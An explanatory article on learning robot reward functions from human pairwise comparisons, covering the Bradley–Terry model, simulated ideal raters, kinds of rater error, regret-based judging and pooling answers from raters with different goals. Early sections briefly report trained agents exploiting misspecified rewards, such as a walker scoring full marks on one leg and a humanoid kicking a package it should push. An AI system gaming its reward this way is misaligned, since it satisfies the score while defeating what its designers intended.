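# Learning one robot reward from many different raters, compared with a single ideal rater

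## How does a robot learn a reward from one person's comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine using people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to increase its total score. In the preference-based version, a rater instead watches pairs of short recordings of the machine and picks the better one from each pair, and software fits a reward function to those choices. Developers of language models use the same technique, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback.

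A robot that works among many people will have many raters, who will differ in skill, attention and taste. Yet researchers developed most methods for learning a reward from comparisons with a single simulated rater who never makes a mistake. How far a group can replace that rater depends a good deal on how a method turns one person's choices into a numerical reward, and on what information is lost in the process.

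### Why not write the reward by hand?

The reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. It is far from clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles measures whether an egg is scrambled. Engineers sometimes add sensors to get around this. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers that detect a door opening and thermal cameras that detect pouring.

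Even with good sensors, a hand-written reward can fail, because training finds whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour the reward's author never pictured. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates this with a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. She did not think of lava when she wrote the reward, so it does not penalise lava, and the robot drives into it. Lee and colleagues saw this happen with the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that many laboratories use as a test. Trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human rater on the research team, it walked on both legs.

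Language models can now write reward code that matches or beats experts' code on standard tasks, but writing a reward that produces the intended behavior is still hard. In an example from *RDA* (2026), a humanoid was supposed to push a package smoothly, but it kicked or threw the package under both a human-written reward and a machine-written one.

Judging a robot's behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Many people who could never steer a legged robot through a backflip can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Demonstration works badly for robots that have many joints and aren't shaped like humans, and people don't always want a machine to behave as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

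### The loop

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action based on what it senses. A segment is a short recorded stretch of behaviour, formally a list of observations and the actions that followed them. The return is the sum of the rewards along a segment. Over a whole run, researchers usually discount the rewards so that later ones count a little less. The procedure of Christiano and colleagues, described next, uses these terms.

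1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the software records what happens.
2. The software cuts segments out of the recordings and selects pairs of them.
3. The rater watches both segments of a pair and answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The software throws away answers of the last kind.
4. A learning algorithm fits the reward function, here a neural network, to all the answers so far.
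5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more of the fitted reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

In the 2017 experiments, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and hired raters typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the raters' answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons in under an hour.

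Collecting new comparisons during training lets the rater judge what the policy has since learned to do, which exposes gaps in the fitted reward. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start, from a simulated rater, the reward covered only the kind of behaviour that the untrained policy produced. In the video game Pong, this sometimes led to a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

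PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, became the standard version of the loop. A new policy moves at random, and a rater can say little of use about two clips of it. So PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without a rater, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited (the reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest earlier state). PEBBLE also keeps old recordings and recomputes all their rewards after every refit of the reward function. The 2017 method mostly discarded old recordings because each refit made their rewards out of date. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward, the reward function built into the task. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward,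 even where it had 2,100 comparisons.

### From choices to a reward

Step 4 needs an assumption about how reward gives rise to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write R(σ) for the return of segment σ. The chance that the rater prefers segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma_2)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\beta R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(\sigma_2) - R(\sigma_1)]}}$$

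For a given rater, the chance of choosing one segment over another depends only on the difference between their returns. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The number β measures how rational the rater is. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either segment. As β grows, the rater chooses the segment with the higher return more often, and at infinity always chooses it.

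To fit the reward function, the software searches for the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\big]$$

Here (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater chose segment 1, (0, 1) if the rater chose segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. An answer adds a lot to the loss if the current reward function gave it a low probability, and almost nothing if that probability was close to 1.

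For example, a robot hands a person a cup, and each handover has two features, speed and clearance (the distance the robot keeps from the person's body). Segment 1 scores (0.8, 0.2) and segment 2 scores (0.5, 0.6), so the first is faster and the second keeps further away. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, as in the work of Bıyık and colleagues. If the rater's weights are (1, 2), so that clearance counts double, segment 1 has a return of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and segment 2 has a return of 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. At β = 1, this gap of 0.5 means the rater prefers segment 2 with probability 0.62.

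The robot does not know the weights. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, (1, 2) and (2, 1), equally likely. Under (2, 1), the returns are 1.8 and 1.6, so the rater would choose segment 2 with probability 0.45. If the rater chooses segment 2, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice under it. The even odds become 0.62 to 0.45, or about 58:42, in favor of (1, 2).

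| | β = 1 | β = 10 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing segment 2 under weights (1, 2) | 0.62 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Chance of choosing segment 2 under weights (2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Odds of (1, 2) against (2, 1) after one choice of segment 2 | 58:42 | 89:11 | 100:0 |
| Expected information from the answer, in bits | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1 |

The last row shows how much β matters. One comparison yields at most one bit of information. Here, a rater who makes no errors provides the whole bit, while a rater with β = 1 provides about a fiftieth of it. β also determines how far a given choice should shift the software's estimate. Software that assumes β = 10 when the rater's β is really 1 will move to 89:11 on evidence that supports only 58:42.

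A neural network has millions of weights, so the software can't compare a short list of hypotheses. Instead, it adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. When the rater chooses segment 2 once, the loss is 0.47 under (1, 2) and 0.80 under (2, 1), so the fit still moves towards (1, 2).

The model can be wrong about people in ways that β doesn't cover. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute the premise that people judge a segment by the sum of the rewards within it.

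### What comparisons leave open

Some facts about a reward function can't be learned from comparisons, however many the rater makes. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every time step raises the returns of two segments of equal length by the same amount, so the difference in return doesn't change and the rater's choices don't either. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the fitted rewards to an average of zero.

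The constant is often harmless, but it matters when the robot can influence how long a task lasts. A bonus on every step gives the robot more reward for holding the cup within the person's reach than for handing it over, while a penalty on every step favors finishing quickly, perhaps too quickly. Knox and colleagues list variable length among the conditions under which choices based on summed reward may not identify a reward function whose best policy is the right one. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem incidentally. The researchers had removed early endings from their tasks because a robot whose run stops when it falls over can learn that falling is bad without any rater's help.

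Comparisons also don't reveal the reward's scale unless β is known. Weights of (1, 2) with β = 10 predict the same choices as weights of (10, 20) with β = 1, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. Most software sets β to 1 and fits the scale along with the rest of the reward. The scale doesn't matter for one rater, since the policy that maximises a reward also maximises ten times that reward, but it does matter when somebody wants to add one person's reward to another's.

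### Choosing the pairs, and other ways of asking

If most answers carry a small fraction of a bit, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the rater those on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking at random. Lee and colleagues tested this method and another that picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50. Both beat random picking on a simulated four-legged robot with a simulated rater, but neither did on simpler bodies.

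However, a prediction of 50:50 can mean either that the model has not yet learned what the rater wants or that the rater cannot tell the segments apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which they consider a useless question. They proved that a pair of identical clips gets the highest score under volume removal, a popular criterion for selecting questions. Their own criterion is the expected information shown in the last row of the table, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rater's weights. This favours pairs that the robot cannot predict but the rater can answer easily. The robot can also use this criterion to decide when to stop, which is when even the best remaining question is not worth the rater's effort. In studies with human raters and a physical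 robot arm, the full method learned more efficiently than the alternatives, and the raters preferred it.

Besides comparing two segments, a rater can rank a whole set of them or label single attempts good or bad. Raters can also give numerical scores, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the either-or choice with a slider that records how much better one segment is, and people taught a physical drink-serving robot more effectively with the slider. Each demonstration carries far more information than a comparison but is coarser. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards yields at least as much information as the reverse order. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based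 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added labels that record why the rater preferred a segment.

### The ideal rater

The ideal rater is a program that computes the true reward of both segments and always picks the one with the higher total. In the notation above, it has β → ∞. Papers call it an oracle or a perfect scripted teacher.

Using a program as the rater is practical because it answers at once and applies the same standard on every run. Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times to average out luck. At 1,400 comparisons a run and three to five seconds an answer, a person would need between 12 and 19 hours to complete the ten runs behind a single line on a graph, and as long again to test a small change to the algorithm. The program's answers also come from a known true reward, which researchers can use to score the result. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark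 for such algorithms, uses normalised return, which is the total true reward that the trained policy earns divided by what a policy trained directly on the true reward earns. Researchers can't calculate this for a human rater because they can't observe a person's reward function directly.

The program is "ideal" only in the sense that it never errs relative to the reward somebody wrote for the benchmark. In the Walker's case, that reward gave full marks to walking on one leg, so an ideal rater built on it would not penalize the one-legged gait. The human who objected to the gait would be wrong by the benchmark's measure.

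Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an ideal rater's error-free comparisons can reveal strictly less about a reward function than noisy ones. Suppose the robot can hand over a cup slowly, which always goes tolerably, or quickly, which goes perfectly half the time and spills the drink otherwise. An ideal rater always ranks perfect above tolerable above spilled, but we can't tell from that ranking whether the quick handover is worth the risk. With a Bradley–Terry rater, the frequency of errors also shows how large the differences are. If the rater picks tolerable over spilled 95% of the time and perfect over tolerable only 60% of the time, the gaps in return are 2.9 and 0.4 (in units of 1/β), so the quick handover is a bad gamble. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors that follow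 the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Real raters provide neither, so the result is not a reason to prefer careless raters.

The same property causes a problem in fitting. If no answer contradicts the ranking, doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss, so the rewards would grow without limit. Penalizing large network weights limits this growth, so the scale of the learned rewards depends partly on the penalty the engineer chooses.

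### Large robot models in 2025 and 2026

The robots in the 2017 and 2021 experiments were mostly simulated, and each learned a single task from scratch. Laboratories now start from vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Comparing two clips is one of several ways to train these models on people's judgements.

This approach is still used on physical robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had raters compare a Franka robot arm's attempts at folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. The team found that "which is better overall?" was often a poor question. For example, one attempt picks up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The team therefore let raters name their own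 criteria and compare the attempts on each, then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model that takes the criterion's name as an input. For the toast task alone, raters made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 different labels. Across four physical tasks, with 20 trials per method, the resulting policies did 38 percentage points better than the next best method.

Simulated results suggest that the gain comes from combining behaviors the recordings showed only separately. On a rearrangement task, using separate criteria gave a success rate of 0.84, against 0.79 for ordinary comparisons with the same number of answers, a gap well inside the margin of error. The improvement was clear on a task where the recordings showed fast work only on the wrong peg and slow work on the right one. The separate criteria let the policy work fast on the right peg, which no recording had shown.

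Other groups generate comparisons without a human rater. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, using automatically generated comparisons. These rank a successful attempt above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one that does not, and a video running forwards above the same video partly rewound. In tests on physical robots, policies that learned with this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. In *SPEAR* (2026), a vision-language model answers the questions that would otherwise go to a human rater. The accuracy of automatic judges remains a concern. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models against labels that people had checked and found large, uneven differences in accuracy between robots and scenes. It also reports that even small reward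 errors can limit what a robot learns.

Corrections are the third source. When an operator takes over from a robot mid-task, *PreferenceFlow* (2026) treats the human's action as preferred to the one the robot proposed. It fits a Bradley–Terry score to these comparisons and uses the score to steer a large model without retraining it. *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses no comparisons. Its method, RECAP, trains a network on past successes and failures to estimate how well a task is going. It tags each action according to whether it improved on that estimate, then trains the robot model to produce actions with the favourable tag. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a later model for desktop tasks, also uses RECAP. It gives the favourable tag to the robot's own actions only if they pass a threshold, but to every action a human operator took.

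## How do real raters differ from the ideal one?

People depart from the ideal rater in at least five ways. They make random errors, miss details, judge by something other than summed reward, sometimes answer the wrong way round, and want different things. The remedies have little in common, so "noise" is a poor name for all five. In the earlier cup handover example, if the robot's designers care more about clearance than speed, the ideal rater always chooses segment 2, the slower handover that keeps further from the person's body.

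| Difference | Why a person might choose segment 1 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Their attention slipped, and next time they will choose segment 2 | More answers |
| Limited skill | They can't tell from the video how close the gripper came | A better view, or training |
| A different way of judging | They look at where the clip leaves the robot, as well as what happens in it | A different formula for fitting the reward |
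| Reversed answers | They think they should mark the worse clip | Turning their answers round |
| Different goals | They are in a hurry and will accept less clearance | No correction; somebody has to decide how much their wishes count |

All the raters except the person in a hurry share the designers' goal, and a good enough method could in principle recover it from their answers. The person in a hurry has a different goal and has made no error, so correcting their answer would mean overruling them.

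### Why the labels alone may not settle it

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the two handovers once, and 600 choose segment 2. Perhaps all of them have weights of (1, 2) on speed and clearance and a rationality β of about 0.8, which would produce that split. Perhaps nobody erred, and 400 of them have weights of (2, 1) instead. Or perhaps 400 of them misread the instructions. All three explanations predict the same split, so we could not tell them apart even if another 10,000 people made the same comparison.

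Recording who gave each answer and asking everyone again helps show why raters disagree. If random error causes a 60/40 split, a person's two answers will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If taste or a misreading causes it, the two answers will always match. To tell taste from misreading, the robot can show a handover that is both faster and further away than the alternative. People in a hurry will choose it, and people who misread the instructions will reject it.

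Even that test works only if nobody wants slow handovers at close range. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with reward r and a β of −1 has the same probability of making each choice as a rater with reward −r and a β of 1. The designers therefore can't tell a reversed rater from one with the opposite goal using comparisons alone, and need some outside knowledge of what people could plausibly want.

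### The standard simulated rater

Lee and colleagues built a rater with adjustable faults into B-Pref, their 2021 benchmark. Given two segments of H steps each, the program does the following:

1. It skips the pair if both returns are below a threshold, δ_skip, because neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. It answers "equal" if the returns differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal.
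3. Otherwise it draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry model, replacing the return R with a weighted return G that can favour recent steps.
4. It flips that choice with probability ε, the mistake rate.

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

γ sets how short-sighted the rater is. At γ = 1, every step counts equally. At γ = 0.8, a step ten steps before the end counts 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 times as much as the last one, and the final ten steps of a long clip carry 89% of the weight. B-Pref uses a milder 0.9, so the same step counts 0.35 times as much as the last.

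Both β and ε produce wrong answers, but errors from β become rarer as the gap in return between the two segments grows, while errors from ε do not. A rater with β = 1 and ε = 0 picks the worse segment 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, and 0.7% of the time when it is 5. A rater with infinite β and ε = 0.1 is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the gap.

### Which faults do the most damage?

B-Pref starts from the ideal rater and changes one setting at a time. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the 2017 method both performed well with raters who skip pairs or declare ties, but often performed badly with raters who give wrong answers. They published these scores as graphs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues reran the tests with B-Pref's code and printed the numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024). The table shows their results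 for PEBBLE on three simulated robots, averaged over ten runs.

| Simulated rater | Setting changed | Four-legged walking, 2,000 answers | Two-legged walking, 1,000 answers | Arm pressing a button, 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | none | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
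| Noisy | β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The scores are normalised returns averaged over the whole of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise them. A score above 1 means the robot did better with the learned reward than with the true one.

When one answer in ten was wrong, the four-legged robot's score fell by about 40% and the two-legged robot's by about 10%. The mistaken rater's answers led to the lowest score, or close to it, at nearly every number of answers that Metcalf and colleagues tried. The noisy rater's effect varied much more by task, from as harmful as the mistaken rater's for the four-legged robot to harmless in the button task. One likely reason is that setting β = 1 does not fix the rater's error rate, which also depends on how large the gaps in reward are in each task.

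Raters who declared ties did at least as well as the ideal rater in all three columns, although the differences are within the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues found the same on the four-legged robot. The ideal rater must pick a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, and the reward is then fitted to a trivial difference as if it were a definite preference.

Better algorithms raise the scores, but imperfect raters still lead to lower scores than the ideal one. Metcalf and colleagues also trained the reward network to predict what happens after each action, which lets it learn from recordings that nobody has rated. On the four-legged robot, one version of this method scored 1.3 with the ideal rater, 1.0 with the noisy one, and 0.70 with the mistaken one.

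All six simulated raters share one true reward. Tests that use them one at a time measure how much harm rater errors do, but they can't measure what happens when people want different things.

### Missed details and reversed answers

Averaging ratings removes errors only if different people make different ones. If a camera angle hides the gap between the gripper and the body, a hundred raters will all miss it.

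In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm putting cans into bins, then interviewed them. Participants overlooked details that didn't stand out, and they had to settle on criteria before they knew what the robot could do. One man began by marking down any attempt that knocked a can over, because he assumed the robot couldn't pick up a fallen can. He changed his priorities after seeing it do so, so his early and late answers followed different rules.

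The team then built an interface that highlights unusual features of each attempt and when they occur. In a test, 42 people each compared 105 pairs. Those with the new interface answered more consistently than those with an ordinary one, but took longer.

*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists other habits documented in survey research: fatigue, distraction, a tendency to choose the first or last option, and "straightlining", in which a person gives the same response every time without looking. The effect of straightlining depends on the interface. If the software randomly shuffles the clips between left and right, a person who always presses the right arrow gives random answers. If it always puts the newer behaviour on the right, the same person appears to prefer the newer behaviour every time.

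They also warn that raters may misunderstand what the robot is trying to do, which makes their answers misleading. In the extreme case, a rater reverses every answer, which corresponds to a negative β. Such a rater is as informative as the ideal one, because anyone who knew about the reversal could flip the answers and get the full bit from each. But software that assumes a positive β will learn to do the opposite of what the rater wants. There is little evidence on how common such raters are, but a few would matter. If one rater in ten reverses everything and the others are perfect, 10% of the pooled labels are wrong, the same share as with B-Pref's mistaken rater. Identifying that one rater and flipping their answers would fix the data, but this wouldn't work if the errors came from ten slightly careless raters.

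### Judging by regret

The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within a clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, a quantity called regret. Where actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here V* is the most reward a perfect policy could still collect from a given situation. The Bradley–Terry model is unchanged except that negative regret replaces the return.

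For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

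This matters for short clips because they often end before the consequences arrive. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed reward is higher for the first car because only the second has hit anything by the end of its clip.

They tested the idea with people and a game character, a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually paid a small cost for each step. Online workers first learned the game, with points expressed as dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The final dataset held 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers that the researchers had held back, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. Put another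 way, the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 0.57, and the usual model about 0.54. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts single answers well. (Ties explain part of this, because a tie costs at least 0.69 under any model.)

With few answers, rewards fitted using the regret model led to near-perfect play more often than those fitted using the other model. Both models led to near-perfect play when there were many answers, so choosing the wrong one did little harm in this game.

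The researchers excluded any player who preferred hitting a sheep, on the grounds that they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. This was reasonable because the researchers had told the players what to value. Nobody tells a household robot's owners what to value, so a similar filter could remove a minority's preferences along with the errors.

Judging by regret also lets the ideal rater show whether a quick handover is worth the risk of a spill. An error-free rater who judges this way prefers the quick handover whenever the risk is worth taking, even in a clip where the drink spills. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers of this kind identify the right policy without relying on random errors. The proof makes the demanding assumption that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it and ignore luck.

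People can learn to judge differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to judge by either summed reward or regret. Showing the relevant number beside each clip worked well, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people in one way of judging also worked, although in a follow-up the effect did not last when they moved to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Two groups of raters with the same goals could therefore disagree because they used different interfaces.

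Real raters may prefer a clip with a lower return even when they can see the returns, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips with each clip's return shown above it as a tiebreaker, and in some pairs most of them chose the clip with the lower return. An experiment that treats the true reward as the standard would count those choices as errors.

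Real raters also differ from the ideal one in how they weigh risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, build on evidence that people give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, they generated comparisons from raters with this tendency. A model that accounted for this tendency recovered much better rewards than one that weighted outcomes by their probabilities.

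### Judging by what the robot can do

Regret compares behaviour with what a perfect robot would do next, but a rater may have a less capable robot in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that steers perfectly and much worse for one that wobbles. Two people who both want to arrive quickly and safely can give opposite answers because they disagree about how well the car steers. In the paper's model, the rater scores each action by how well things would go if the robot then behaved as the rater expects.

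To test this on people, researchers recruited 259 participants online and showed some of them a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The researchers analyzed responses from 46 people per group who had passed attention checks, using only the answers in which participants were extremely confident.

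People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we drew one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. There were many exclusions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

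A simulation suggests that raters' wrong beliefs can lead to worse results. A game character crossed a grid with cliffs and slipped, meaning it moved at random, on some fraction of its steps. Simulated raters compared its routes, some knowing the true slip rate and others assuming a higher or lower one. When the character never slipped, it earned 7.92 points with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who thought it slipped half the time. When it did slip half the time, it lost 7.36 points with correctly informed raters and 8.45 with raters who thought it never slipped. At a slip rate of 10%, however, it earned more with raters who thought it never slipped (3.11 points) than with correctly informed raters (1.47).

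This problem especially affects groups of raters. Those who join early in training see a clumsy robot and those who join later see a competent one, so their answers may differ even if they have the same goals. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the robot's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour from time to time.

### Wanting different things

The can-sorting interviews also give direct evidence that raters have different goals. All 12 people watched the same robot do the same job, and each named either safety or efficiency as the top priority. They correspond to the people with weights of (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the handover example. A clearer video would not make them agree. Twelve people aged 19 to 28 are enough to show that these goals differ, but not how common each one is.

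Preferences about physical contact matter more, because a care robot that gets them wrong can hurt somebody. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 98 people with an average age of 58, many of whom had limited mobility or other disabilities. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body. For practical help, they most readily accepted contact with the arms, hands and back, and rarely accepted it on the buttocks or genitals. A robot could learn from these group-wide patterns to treat an arm differently from a hip, but not how much one patient differs from the next.

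The team used the survey to build simulated patients. They set each body part's comfort limit at 70% of the force at which contact becomes painful, then reduced it further for regions that few people had selected. A simulated robot gave bed baths to three of these patients, who had differing preferences. When it learned each patient's priorities from their complaints, it exceeded their comfort limits significantly less often than when it followed one fixed order of priorities taken from the survey. The researchers chose how these patients differed, so the result shows the effect of ignoring such differences but not how large they are among real patients.

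They also tried the system on a physical arm with eight people, none of whom had visible mobility limitations. Seven preferred it to a simpler controller that changed its priorities whenever a force went over a limit. That controller was adaptive too, so the trial doesn't compare personal priorities with average ones.

Madan and colleagues add that the same person's comfort varies with posture, clothing and tiredness. A patient who accepts a firm push on the shoulder in the morning may reject the same push at night. Unless the software records the circumstances, it cannot distinguish this variation from random error.

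## What reward results when everyone's comparisons are treated as one person's?

The simplest way to learn from a group is to combine everyone's answers, without names, and fit one "pooled" reward function with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Software does this by default because the formula doesn't identify the rater. Pooling weights every comparison equally, so a person who answers 500 questions counts ten times as much as a person who answers 50. Even when everyone answers equally often, the pooled reward can differ from any one person's reward and from the average of their rewards.

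### Raters who share a goal

Suppose half the answers come from a careful rater with β = 1 and half from a rater who answers at random. When two segments differ in return by 2, the careful rater picks the better one 88% of the time and the random rater 50% of the time, so 69% of the pooled answers favour it. If we treat those answers as coming from a single rater with β = 1, we infer a difference of only 0.80.

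| True difference in return | Careful rater picks the better segment | Pooled share | Difference the fit infers from that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

The random answers keep the pooled share from rising above 75%, so the inferred difference can't exceed 1.10. Large differences shrink much more than small ones, which matters when the robot has to weigh a risk. If every difference shrank by the same factor, the robot would behave exactly as before.

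If a spilled drink in the risky handover example is worth 0, a tolerable handover 4 and a perfect one 6, the pooled answers imply a reward gap of 1.05 from spilled to tolerable, 0.80 from tolerable to perfect, and 1.09 from spilled to perfect. No three rewards can have those gaps, because the first two add up to 1.85, not 1.09. When all three pairs are asked about equally often, the fitted rewards are a compromise of 0, 0.80 and 1.38. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that in general a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of different ones.

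If the slow handover is always tolerable, while the quick one is perfect 60% of the time and spills the drink otherwise, the quick handover averages 3.6 on the true reward and the slow one 4. On the pooled reward, the quick one averages 0.83 and the slow one 0.80. The robot would therefore choose the quick handover, even though it is worse by the only standard either rater has expressed.

The fit still put the three outcomes in the right order. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), a study of chess-style ratings based on the same formula, gives conditions under which this always happens. With enough data, the fit recovers the true order if all pairs are compared equally often and a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to beat any third option. Raters who share a goal meet the second requirement as long as none of them has a negative β.

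The second requirement is easy to break. Suppose four behaviours are worth 0, 2, 3 and 4, and our two raters compare only 4 with 0, 2 with 0, and 3 with 2. The fit places the behaviour worth 4 at 1.05 and the one worth 3 at 0.80 + 0.47 = 1.27, because it shrinks two small differences less than one large one. The fitted reward therefore ranks the worse behaviour above the better one, though neither rater would, and more data on the same pairs would not correct this.

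### Raters who want different things

Of 100 raters, 60 rank three behaviours A > B > C and 40 rank them B > C > A, and none of them makes mistakes. A is most raters' first choice and beats both B and C by 60 to 40. Yet if the raters see all pairs equally often, fitting one reward to their pooled comparisons gives A a reward of 0, B 0.31 and C −1.24, so a robot that maximises this reward does B.

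| Comparison | Share of raters | Share the pooled reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit mispredicts the shares for every pair but matches each option's total, meaning the sum of its shares against the other options. The observed totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. The predicted shares add up to the same totals; for A, the sum is 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20.

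This follows from minimising the loss. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each option's reward is zero, which works out to

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here rᵢ is the fitted reward of option i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of raters who prefer i to j. The left side is the total that the fitted reward predicts, and the right side is the actual total. If we also count each option as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides, every option is compared with the same set of options. The left side then depends on i only through rᵢ and increases with rᵢ, so an option with a larger total must have a higher reward.

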